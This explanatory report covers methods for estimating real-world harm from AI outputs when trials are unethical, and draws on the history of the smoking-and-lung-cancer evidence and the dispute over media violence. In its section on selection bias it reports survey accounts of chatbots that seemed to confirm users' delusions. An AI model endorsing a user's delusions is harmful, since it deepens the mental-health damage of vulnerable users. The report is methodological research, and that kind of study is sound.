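# Estimating real-world harm from AI outputs when experiments would be unethical

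## What harm from AI outputs means and why trials are ruled out

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and computer code, some of which may hurt people. A chatbot may encourage a user's delusions, or a language model may give useful advice to someone planning an attack. The harm these outputs cause is the harm that occurs beyond what would have happened without them. Medicine normally answers such causal questions with randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose who receives a treatment so that the groups differ only by the treatment and by chance. But it would be unethical to randomly assign people to suffer delusions, abuse or attacks. Estimates of harm from AI outputs therefore rest on less direct evidence, such as trials of harmless tasks, incident reports, surveys that follow users over time, and sudden changes in who can use a system.

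*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. According to the report, misuse for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

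### Harm as a comparison

An injury can follow an AI output without being caused by it. A causal definition therefore measures harm as the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people if the output had not been available. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) adopt a version that compares an action with a specified default, which can be something other than doing nothing.

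The definition handles some cases poorly. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The simple comparison finds no harm because the refugees would have died either way, yet most people would think the drone harmed them. The same problem arises if a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that they would otherwise have found on a forum an hour later. People can also disagree about the default. If an automated scan reader misses an operable tumour and the patient dies, the family compares this death with what would have happened if a human doctor had read the scan. The hospital compares it with the results of using the system on everyone, which are better overall. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a real disagreement about the default, which a definition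 should make explicit. The simple comparison is usually adequate for estimates across a population, provided the estimate names its default, but the problem in the drone example matters a good deal when assigning blame in a single case.

Researchers also face a practical obstacle because they can never observe the same person's outcome both with an exposure (contact with the suspected cause), Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The causal effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), so Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, describes causal estimation as a missing-data problem. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect over a group.

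Take an invented case. One million people use a chatbot for a year, and 30 in every 100,000 of them enter hospital with a psychotic episode. Without the chatbot, the figure for the same people would have been 24. That is 300 admissions instead of 240, or 60 extra cases. Several measures express the same gap:

- The risk difference is 30 − 24 = 6 per 100,000.
- The risk ratio, the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, is 30/24 = 1.25.
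- The attributable fraction among the exposed, the share of their cases that the exposure accounts for, is (30 − 24)/30 = 20%.

The same 60 extra cases are a 25% rise over the 240 that would have happened anyway and a 20% attributable share of the 300 that did happen. A study of a few thousand people could easily miss a ratio this small, but with 100 million users it would mean 6,000 extra admissions a year.

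### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Evaluators of misuse usually ask about marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with the internet, books and other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. An analyst first names the threat, then sets out the risk and the defences that exist without such models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient by themselves to demonstrate added risk, but did not call them wrong.

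The framework is needed because knowing what a model can do is rarely enough to judge how much risk it adds. A model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds no risk if an encyclopaedia has the same facts. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found clear added risk in sexualised images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but downloadable models let people without editing skills make them. Assessments of added risk also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

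Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute, or total, risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). A developer can compare a new model with human performance, the technology of 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. The argument for comparing with competitors is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. Williams and colleagues reply that some risks, such as bad health advice or assistance with suicide, probably grow with the number of users, so a second poorly safeguarded product adds harm even when one already exists.

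Small increases in risk can also add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model may look safe compared with the last while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk in the invented example by 5%, it would climb from 24 to 39 per 100,000. A company deciding on one release may reasonably use the recent baseline, but estimating AI's total effect on the world requires a baseline without AI. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against existing tools and models.

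### From capability to injury

Several steps separate an AI model's ability to produce something dangerous from an injury to a person. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. In their model of an attack, expected damage is the product of the number of people who try, how often each tries in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If AI doubles the chance of success, expected damage doubles. If the easier task also attracts twice as many attackers, expected damage quadruples, and a study that measured only the chance of success would miss the effect of the additional attackers.

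| Link | What it covers | Can researchers randomise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can produce | Yes. Testers can compare models and safeguards without exposing anyone. |
| Access | Who can reach the model, and with what safeguards | In part. Developers can give ordinary users different versions, but nobody may hand would-be offenders an unguarded one. |
| Attempt | Whether someone tries to do harm, or acts on a harmful answer | No. Inducing it would be unethical and often a crime. |
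| Success | Whether the attempt works | Only with a harmless substitute task that needs the same skills. |
| Injury | What happens to the victim or user | No, on ethical grounds, and serious injuries are usually too rare as well. |

When the person at risk is the user, there may be no attacker. A chatbot's reply can lead the user to believe or do something that results in injury.

According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, the same ethical barrier limits researchers to observational studies of toxic substances in humans, except for trials of drugs whose expected benefits outweigh their risks. This exception also applies to AI. An ethics board could approve a trial of a chatbot meant to relieve depression, or one that asks heavy chatbot users to stop for a month. Researchers can also study the success link with randomised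 uplift trials, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on substitute tasks.

Even if every ethics board approved a trial, the rarity of the harms would still be an obstacle. A trial would need about 1.2 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 24 and 30 cases per 100,000 at the 5% significance level. For mass-casualty attacks, no sample is large enough. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk, but it also means there are no cases to count.

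### Confounding, selection and measurement

Without a trial, researchers must find the missing rate of 24 per 100,000 elsewhere, usually among people who did not use the system. This works if those people's outcomes match what would have happened to the users without it, but often they do not.

Confounding arises when a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. They found at least moderate depression in 32.0% of those who used AI daily and 25.9% of the rest, and the association remained after adjustment for age, income and other sociodemographic factors. An earlier psychiatric illness, which the survey could not exclude, might lead people both to use chatbots more and to score higher for depression. Depression may also lead people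 to use AI more, and Perlis and colleagues consider their results "equally consistent" with that. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. The survey is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't provide an estimate of harm. One way to investigate is to use a negative control, a comparison in which the exposure cannot cause the outcome, so any association between them indicates bias.

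Selection bias arises when entry into the data depends on both exposure and outcome, or on their causes. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is an extreme case. It analyzed 185 survey responses from people who believed a chatbot had damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Respondents often described delusions and chatbots that seemed to confirm them. But every response had to involve both chatbot use and a reported harm. Because the sample excludes unharmed users and people who became deluded without a chatbot, it can't be used to calculate a risk ratio. It may also overstate how often chatbots endorse delusions, since people who saw that happen have more reason to blame the chatbot and respond. Researchers can make some corrections when outside data cover the missing groups.

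Measurement error means recording an exposure or outcome wrongly. Perlis and colleagues asked people how often they used AI, on a scale from never to several times a day, and people remember such habits poorly. If the mistakes are unrelated to depression, they usually make the difference between users and non-users look smaller. Suppose that in the invented example users and non-users are equally numerous, and that a fifth of each group gives the wrong answer. The apparent risks become 28.8 and 25.2 per 100,000, and the ratio shrinks from 1.25 to 1.14. Mistakes that are related to depression are worse because they can create an association where none exists, for example if depressed people remember more of their AI use than others do.

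### Harm in general and harm to one person

Courts and bereaved families often ask whether something harmed a particular person, which population studies cannot answer directly. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, distinguish general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the disease in a given individual. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses general causation.

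Evidence that an exposure causes harm in general can sometimes nearly settle whether it caused harm in a particular case. The medicolegal paper *INFERENCE* gives a risk of lung cancer 25 times higher in smokers than in non-smokers. The attributable fraction is then 24/25, or 96%, and few people would doubt that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. For the chatbot, with a risk ratio of 1.25, the fraction is 20%. A court that asks whether the exposure was more likely than not the cause needs a fraction above one half, which requires a risk ratio above 2.

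Even that rule is unreliable, because the attributable fraction counts net extra cases. Höfler warns against reading it as the probability that the exposure caused one person's case. An exposure may cause an illness that would have come later anyway, without adding to the long-run total. It may also protect some people while harming others. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, distinguish people who fall ill only if exposed from those who fall ill only if not exposed. Suppose the chatbot in the example kept 100 people out of hospital and put 160 in. The net figure is still 60 and the attributable fraction still 20%, yet the chatbot caused 160 of the 300 admissions, more than half. No count of cases can distinguish this from a chatbot that harmed 60 people and protected nobody.

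*Epidemiological evidence in law* discusses a South Korean Supreme Court decision on diseases with many causes. The court held that an association shows that a factor raises the risk of a disease, but not necessarily that it caused the disease when other risk factors could be involved. Psychosis and suicide also have many causes, so much will depend on the details of the individual case, such as what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it, and how the person was doing before.

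### Why AI is an awkward exposure

These calculations all assume that "exposed" means roughly the same thing for everyone, as it does for people taking the same tablet. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption fits AI badly. A chatbot adapts to each user in real time, so two people who both use it daily receive different interventions, which depend partly on what each has typed. The exposure also changes between measurements when the developer updates the model. A risk ratio for "chatbot use" is therefore an average over many exposures, some of which may no longer exist when the study is published.

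People who never use AI are also exposed to it. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which is a person's own deliberate use, and ambient exposure, which comes from their surroundings. Ambient exposure occurs, for instance, when an algorithm ranks someone's news feed or helps to decide an insurance claim. Exposure also spreads between people, since one person's use can change what their friends see. Non-users are therefore not an unexposed comparison group. Suppose that 2 of the 24 cases per 100,000 among non-users come from AI they never chose to use. The risk in a world without AI would then be 22 per 100,000, and the million users would have suffered 80 extra cases, rather than the 60 estimated by comparing them with non-users.

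Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems by fixing the task and the model, but Parikh and colleagues compare them to studying diet through a single meal. Company logs cover long periods of real use but leave out everyone who does not use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying smoking with data from cigarette purchasers alone. Population surveys include non-users. In one survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. More educated people also tend to be healthier, so users and non-users would differ in health even if AI had no effect.

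Parikh and colleagues sketch a better design, a study of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression. Researchers would track chatbot use for twelve months, through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new depressive episodes. They would adjust for mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. Some problems would remain, because teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, time with a chatbot displaces other activities, and the chatbot will change during the year. In April 2026 Parikh and colleagues wrote that no nationally representative survey yet linked AI use to health outcomes. The survey by Perlis and colleagues, published that January, had linked AI use to depression and weighted its answers to match the national population. But its participants had opted in through internet panels, and it measured use and mood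 at the same time, so it could not show which came first.

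## How smoking was shown to cause lung cancer without a trial

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, thought that better diagnosis could explain only part of this rise, because deaths had climbed as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. The two main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. A trial would have meant making randomly chosen young people smoke for decades. Researchers relied on observational evidence instead, and there was no official verdict in the United States until 1964.

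### Comparing patients in hospital

Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, used a case-control study. This design compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't, so researchers don't have to wait for cases to appear. Two German case-control studies, from 1939 and 1943, had already linked lung cancer to smoking, but according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later.

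Twenty London hospitals told Doll and Hill about their cancer patients. Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed 709 people with lung cancer and, for each of them, a patient of the same sex and similar age who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*), so much of the information came from the minority who did not. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of having smoked were therefore 647/2 among the men with lung cancer and 622/27 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on two non-smokers, but the men with lung cancer had also tended to smoke more. Among the men who smoked, 26.0%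 of those with lung cancer and 13.5% of the controls had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.

Doll and Hill then checked whether their own method could have produced this result. The almoners nearly always knew which cancer a patient had, so they might have pressed the lung cancer patients harder about smoking. But they had also interviewed 209 people who were thought to have lung cancer and later turned out not to. If the almoners had been exaggerating, these people would also have looked like heavy smokers. Only 8% of them reported smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 10% of the other patients without lung cancer and 25% of those who had it. Researchers would now call this a negative control. Patients with chest trouble might also have exaggerated their own smoking, but those with other respiratory diseases reported much the same habits as the other patients without lung cancer.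 The smoking always began before the cancer, so the cancer could not have caused it.

Selection was harder to rule out. In 1946 Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had shown that hospital records can contain associations that do not exist in the general population, because different illnesses bring people into hospital at different rates. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* describes this as a general problem for studies that take their controls from hospital wards. Doll and Hill found no significant difference in smoking between five groups of patients with other diseases, so their controls were unlikely to be unusual. But they could not show that smokers and non-smokers with lung cancer were equally likely to reach the hospitals.

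### Asking first and waiting for deaths

A cohort study avoids that problem by recording people's habits while they are well and then counting who dies. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors about their smoking, and their cohort came to include more than 30,000, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*. The yearly death rate from lung cancer, adjusted for age, rose steadily with the amount smoked:

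- Non-smokers: 7 per 100,000
- Light smokers: 47 per 100,000
- Moderate smokers: 86 per 100,000
- Heavy smokers: 166 per 100,000

The heavy smokers' rate was about 24 times that of the non-smokers. These doctors described their smoking before they fell ill, so illness could not have distorted their answers. Hospital admission also no longer determined who was included in the data.

The statisticians Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a larger study for the American Cancer Society. They followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months, as *The Case Against the Cigarette* (2024) recounts, and found that deaths from lung cancer increased with the number of cigarettes smoked and that ex-smokers had a lower rate. Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, gives their rates as 104 deaths per 100,000 person-years for smokers and 10 for non-smokers, a ratio of 10.7 before rounding.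 (One person followed for one year is one person-year.)

The cohort studies ruled out faulty memories and biased interviewers as explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer, but the link could still have reflected who had agreed to take part, or why some people smoked and others did not. The two strongest critics focused on these possibilities.

### Berkson and the missing smokers

Berkson noticed that the men in Hammond and Horn's study had a lower death rate than American men of the same age, and that more of them were non-smokers than expected. Both facts suggested that the men were not a representative sample. Some seriously ill men had never entered the study, and many healthy smokers had perhaps refused to take part because the results might count against smoking. Together, these absences could create a false association even if smoking were harmless.

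Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, used a numerical example for men aged 50 to 54 to show how uneven participation could raise the death rate among smokers in a study even if smoking were harmless. The example assumes that 80% of men smoke and that smoking has no effect on death. Of the healthy men whom the researchers approach, 99% of non-smokers and 65% of smokers agree to take part. A few men are already seriously ill, and these all agree. Because so many healthy smokers decline, the seriously ill make up 0.41% of the smokers in the study but only 0.27% of the non-smokers. Nearly all of these ill men soon die, so the smokers' death rate comes out 19% higher than the non-smokers'.

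Berkson had found a real source of bias, but it was too small to explain the excess of lung cancer deaths among smokers. Korteweg's model produced a false excess of 17% to 52%, depending on the age group, while Hammond and Horn had observed an excess of 180% to 1,647%. Some of these figures rest on few deaths, but the gap is still very large. More extreme assumptions about who refused would not have closed it, because they would also have raised the modeled death rates from other cancers, where the observed excess was only 13% to 63%.

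A second reply was that bias of this kind should fade as the men who were ill at the start die off, but *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that the association between smoking and lung cancer was stronger later in the study than early on.

Berkson also suspected that the cohort studies were flawed because they linked smoking to so many diseases. Smokers died more often from coronary disease, ulcers, cirrhosis and many other causes, and Berkson asked, "What disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" Coronary disease accounted for by far the most extra deaths, at 363 per 100,000 person-years compared with 94 for lung cancer. Poole thinks Berkson reasoned correctly that either the studies were badly wrong or smoking caused many diseases. Smoking does cause many diseases, so the pattern Berkson found incredible was largely real.

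### Fisher and the shared constitution

Ronald Fisher was a geneticist and the leading statistician of the period, and had done much to develop the theory of randomised experiments. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he pointed out that smokers choose to smoke. If some inherited constitution made people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer, smokers would get more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. A perfectly run cohort study would find the same association whether the cause was smoking or the inherited constitution.

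Fisher had some evidence for the first half of this, that genes influence smoking. Identical twins share all their genes, while non-identical twins share about half. In German data on male twins, 24% of identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other, Fisher produced British data on 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth. Twenty-three of these pairs had similar habits, so his conclusion about smoking was fair.

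Fisher also emphasized an anomaly in the 1950 study. Among smokers, 61.6% of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the controls. Fisher reworked the counts for men at each level of smoking and calculated that inhalers had over 10% fewer cancers than expected. He sarcastically suggested that the researchers should recommend inhaling. Doll and Hill had reported the difference in inhaling themselves. It disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, but they had expected inhalers to have a higher risk and had no good explanation for why they did not.

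Fisher's argument was weak because the twin data showed only that genes affect smoking, not that the same genes cause lung cancer, let alone multiply the risk by ten. The direct test is to compare identical twins of whom one smokes and the other does not. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* cites such a study, published in 1996, far too late to affect the debate, which found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked. *A model of gene-gene and gene-environment interactions*, another analysis based on twins, found that genes account for at most a small part of the variation in lung cancer risk and that smoking dominates.

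Cruder evidence persuaded people in the 1950s. Lung cancer had increased fifteenfold in 25 years, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher accepted this, but replied that the rise over time and the difference between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause. He added that smoking had recently grown most among women, while lung cancer had grown faster among men. Doll and Hill had already addressed the pattern among women in 1950. Most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently begun, and the disease takes decades to develop. Fisher's position was still logically possible, but it required one unknown cause for the difference between smokers and non-smokers and another for the epidemic, whereas smoking could explain both.

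People who stopped smoking were the nearest thing to an experiment. Fisher dismissed their lower death rates as no new evidence of causation, since people who manage to stop may differ in constitution from those who carry on. This is a reasonable objection to a simple comparison of quitters with smokers, but the timing of the benefit makes it less convincing. Among the British doctors, risk had fallen most in those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. Fifty years of follow-up later showed that stopping at 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained about 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life, according to Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004). A gene could explain this pattern only if it determined the age at which people stopped as well as whether they smoked.

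### Cornfield's inequality

Nobody could rule out a hidden factor. Instead, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), a review of the evidence written with Haenszel and other colleagues, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield worked out what such a factor would have to be like. The argument uses only a little algebra, which Poole sets out in full.

Suppose that smoking has no effect and that a hidden factor, such as Fisher's gene, explains everything. People with the factor have a risk *a* of lung cancer, and people without it have a smaller risk *b*. The factor is present in a share *p₁* of smokers and a share *p₀* of non-smokers. Each group's risk is then a weighted average:

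- Smokers' risk = *p₁a* + (1 − *p₁*)*b*
- Non-smokers' risk = *p₀a* + (1 − *p₀*)*b*

Let *R* be the first risk divided by the second, which is the risk ratio that researchers observe. Rearranging gives:

*p₁*/*p₀* = *R* + (*b*/(*a* × *p₀*)) × [*R*(1 − *p₀*) − (1 − *p₁*)]

Smokers have the higher risk, so *R* is above 1 and the factor must be more common among smokers. That makes 1 − *p₀* larger than 1 − *p₁*, so the expression in square brackets is positive. Everything after the plus sign is therefore zero or more, and *p₁*/*p₀* must be at least *R*.

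If smokers have nine times the risk, a hidden factor that explains the whole difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since no more than 100% of smokers can have it, no more than 11% of non-smokers can. The minimum of nine applies only if nobody without the factor ever gets lung cancer. If the factor multiplied the risk by 20, it would have to be more than 15 times as common among smokers. Later authors proved that a factor that multiplied the risk by less than nine could not produce the result at all. For heavy smokers, whose risk Zwahlen gives as about 60 times that of non-smokers, the factor would need to be at least 60 times as common.

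No known trait came close to differing that much between smokers and non-smokers. The largest psychological difference in a 1959 survey was in how many people very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. This was true of 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers, a ratio of 2.6.

The same argument is weak when the risk ratio is small. British doctors who smoked died of coronary disease about 1.3 times as often as those who did not. A hidden factor could explain that difference if it were little more than 1.3 times as common among smokers and raised the risk enough. A weaker factor would also suffice if the gap in prevalence were larger. For example, a trait that triples the risk would be enough if 50% of smokers and 27% of non-smokers had it. The same problem applies to the invented chatbot from the previous section, which had a risk ratio of 1.25. If an earlier psychiatric illness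 multiplied the risk of a psychotic episode by five, and 20% of users but 11% of non-users had had one, the ratio would be exactly 1.25 even if the chatbot were harmless. A later measure, the E-value, summarises this reasoning as a single number for any risk ratio.

Poole argues that Cornfield missed a parallel rule for differences. Subtracting the two risks above gives (*p₁* − *p₀*)(*a* − *b*). Since *a* − *b* cannot be more than 1, a factor that explains the difference in risk must differ in frequency between the groups by at least as much. In the American cohort, smokers' risk of dying from coronary disease over 44 months was 1.3 percentage points higher. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers in the 1959 survey, so it could not have explained the gap even if everyone with a bad temper had died of coronary disease. Poole suspects that neglect of this rule delayed agreement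 about heart disease. The rule is almost useless for rare harms. The chatbot's extra risk was 6 per 100,000, or 0.006 percentage points, and the frequency of practically any trait will differ between users and non-users by more than that.

### The verdict of 1964

In 1962 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, appointed ten scientists to judge the evidence. None had taken a public position on smoking, and the tobacco industry could object to candidates. In the acknowledgements of their report, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964), they thank six cigarette makers, as well as Doll, Cornfield and Berkson.

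The committee accepted that statistics alone cannot prove causation, and used five criteria to judge the evidence. An association should be consistent across studies, strong, specific to the disease, and compatible with what else is known, and the exposure should come before the disease. Hill extended this kind of list to nine viewpoints a year later.

The evidence was overwhelming on consistency and strength. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* counts 25 case-control studies, all but two of which found a statistically significant positive association, with a combined odds ratio of 5.43. Seven cohort studies gave a combined ratio of 10.8, and the lowest ratio in any of them was 4.9. The case-control figure is probably lower in part because many hospital controls had other diseases that smoking causes, and so smoked more than the general public. The association also fit with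 other knowledge. Chemicals in cigarette smoke caused cancer in animals, and men smoked far more than women and had much more lung cancer. In a 1955 American survey, 22.9% of men and 67.5% of women had never smoked. Specificity was the weakest criterion, for the reason Berkson had given.

The committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the more limited data on women pointed the same way. It did not conclude the same about coronary disease, although smoking was associated with far more extra deaths from coronary disease than from lung cancer. The risk ratio for coronary disease was small, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that the association has causal significance". The Surgeon General's reports did not call smoking a cause of coronary disease without qualification until 1979.

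### How the companies used doubt

Much of the early doubt was sincere. Statistical methods were new to medicine, and *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* describes senior statisticians and epidemiologists who worried that untrained investigators would misuse the methods. Fisher was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, but his arguments about genes were worth answering on their merits.

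The companies publicized such doubts outside the journals. In January 1954 they placed a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in hundreds of American newspapers, denying that there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. Liggett & Myers quoted Berkson's scepticism in its annual report for 1957, according to Wikipedia's article *Joseph Berkson*. Another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The strategy worked because observational evidence can never exclude every alternative, so a company can always ask for one more study. Cornfield and colleagues complained in 1959 that people would have accepted the same evidence about a new product that had no industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it.

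The companies also controlled data. The American Tobacco Company published two studies of its own workers that found no extra deaths among smokers. The 1964 committee rejected both, and *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains why. The studies compared a workforce that smoked heavily with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, so the workers looked healthy. They also had no information on which workers smoked. In 2006 an American federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades, suppressed research, and destroyed documents.

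### From cigarettes to chatbots

People choose whether to use AI, as they chose whether to smoke, so Fisher's objection applies directly. Berkson's also applies, because heavy users who like a product may avoid a study that could show it is harmful, while users with a grievance may be eager to join.

Company control of data is a worse problem for AI than it was for tobacco. Doll and Hill needed no data from cigarette manufacturers because doctors could report roughly how much they smoked and death certificates recorded the cause of death. Chatbot users can report their hours of use, but the company holds the full record of what the chatbot wrote and usually has no medical records. So neither the company nor an outside researcher can alone do a study like Doll and Hill's. The American Tobacco Company's studies also show that when a firm studies its own customers or staff, its choice of comparison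 group can hide a harm even if no data are falsified.

Other unusual features of the tobacco case made it easier to show causation. Cigarettes changed slowly, so the same smoking habit meant much the same exposure in 1951 as it did several years later, whereas a chatbot may go through several versions in one year. Smokers had usually started decades before they fell ill, so there was little doubt that the smoking came first. There is a great deal of doubt about whether depression or chatbot use comes first. Lung cancer was also common among smokers. *Genetic predisposition to lung cancer* (Law, 1990) puts the lifetime risk at about 15% for British men who smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day.

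Most importantly, the effect was very large. A tenfold risk easily withstood Korteweg's calculation and Cornfield's inequality, but a risk ratio of 1.25 would withstand neither. If AI harms turn out to have risk ratios near 1.25, coronary disease is a closer precedent than lung cancer. Researchers had large cohorts and good death records for coronary disease in the 1950s, but the official verdict that smoking causes it still took another two decades.

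## Media violence and suicide stories: when laboratory and population studies disagree

Media research has a large body of randomised experiments on people, which tobacco research lacked, because researchers can show someone a violent film for ten minutes but could not make people smoke for decades. It would be unethical to provoke a participant into assaulting someone, so experimenters measure a mild stand-in for violence instead of the outcome that matters most. Other researchers look for effects in crime and death records. The two approaches have sometimes given opposite answers.

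### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, a researcher randomly assigns students or children to watch a clip or play a game that is either violent or non-violent. Film clips usually last five to ten minutes. Participants then get a chance to be mildly aggressive. In the most widely used version, the competitive reaction time task, they believe they are racing an opponent to press a button, and they choose the blast of noise the opponent hears after losing. Louder or longer blasts count as more aggressive.

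Random assignment means that any difference in noise level beyond chance comes from the clip or game. The noise level is harder to interpret, because the experimenter has invited participants to use the noise and it injures nobody. Even if people who choose loud blasts are also more violent in daily life, a film that raises the noise setting may not raise the number of assaults. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, add that commercial games differ in difficulty as well as violence. A game that makes players feel incompetent may anger them whatever its content.

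### The dispute over the average effect

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson et al., 2010) pooled experiments, surveys and studies that followed players over time. It found significant effects on all six outcomes examined, including aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts and empathy, and concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression. Slides by Anderson count 79 results on aggressive behaviour, from 21,681 participants, in the studies that met the team's quality standards.

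In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) objected that many of these studies had little to do with serious aggression. They also argued that the unpublished studies in the analysis were a biased sample, and that unstandardised measures of aggression had inflated the effects. They considered the pooled correlation of 0.15 weak even at face value. Squared, it means that about 2% of the variation in aggression goes along with game violence. The usual reply is that a small effect could still matter to society when nearly all young people play. That is fair, but it assumes that the effect is real and extends to serious violence.

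Anderson and colleagues had looked for publication bias and reported little. Publication bias is the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave the rest unpublished. It can greatly inflate the average published result when the true effect is small. Suppose the true correlation is 0.05 and each experiment has 100 participants. Only correlations of about 0.20 or more reach statistical significance, and about 7 experiments in 100 will find one that large by chance. If journals published only those, the average published correlation would be about 0.24, nearly five times the true value.

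A reanalysis of the same data, *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, found signs of this problem. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average result, but they did not in some groups of experiments, including the "best-practices" experiments on aggressive behaviour. Correcting for the missing results reduced some effects to zero. The corrected effect on aggressive behaviour was too small to expect any single experiment to detect it. The links in one-off surveys mostly held up, but surveys are the weaker design because aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games.

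Studies that follow the same children over time can measure how aggressive they were before the gaming. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 of these samples, covering about 21,000 young people. They found a correlation of 0.059 between aggressive game play and later aggression, which accounts for about a third of one percent of the variation. Some of the disagreement between researchers also comes from comparing only average effects. *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games* argues that rival meta-analyses can agree reasonably well once they report how widely the effects vary.

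### Too many ways to analyse the data

Researchers can also produce false positives by choosing how to analyse their data after seeing it. Przybylski and Weinstein report that more than 125 papers have used the noise task and scored it in more than 155 ways. For example, an analyst can use the loudness of the blasts, their length or a combination, and count the first blast or all of them. If games had no effect and an analyst tried five independent scores, the chance of at least one significant result would be 23% instead of 5%. Scores from a single task overlap, so the real chance is between 5% and 23%. Survey researchers have the same freedom, and three papers based on one survey in Singapore each measured violent gaming differently. This can happen without dishonesty, since each choice can seem reasonable at the time.

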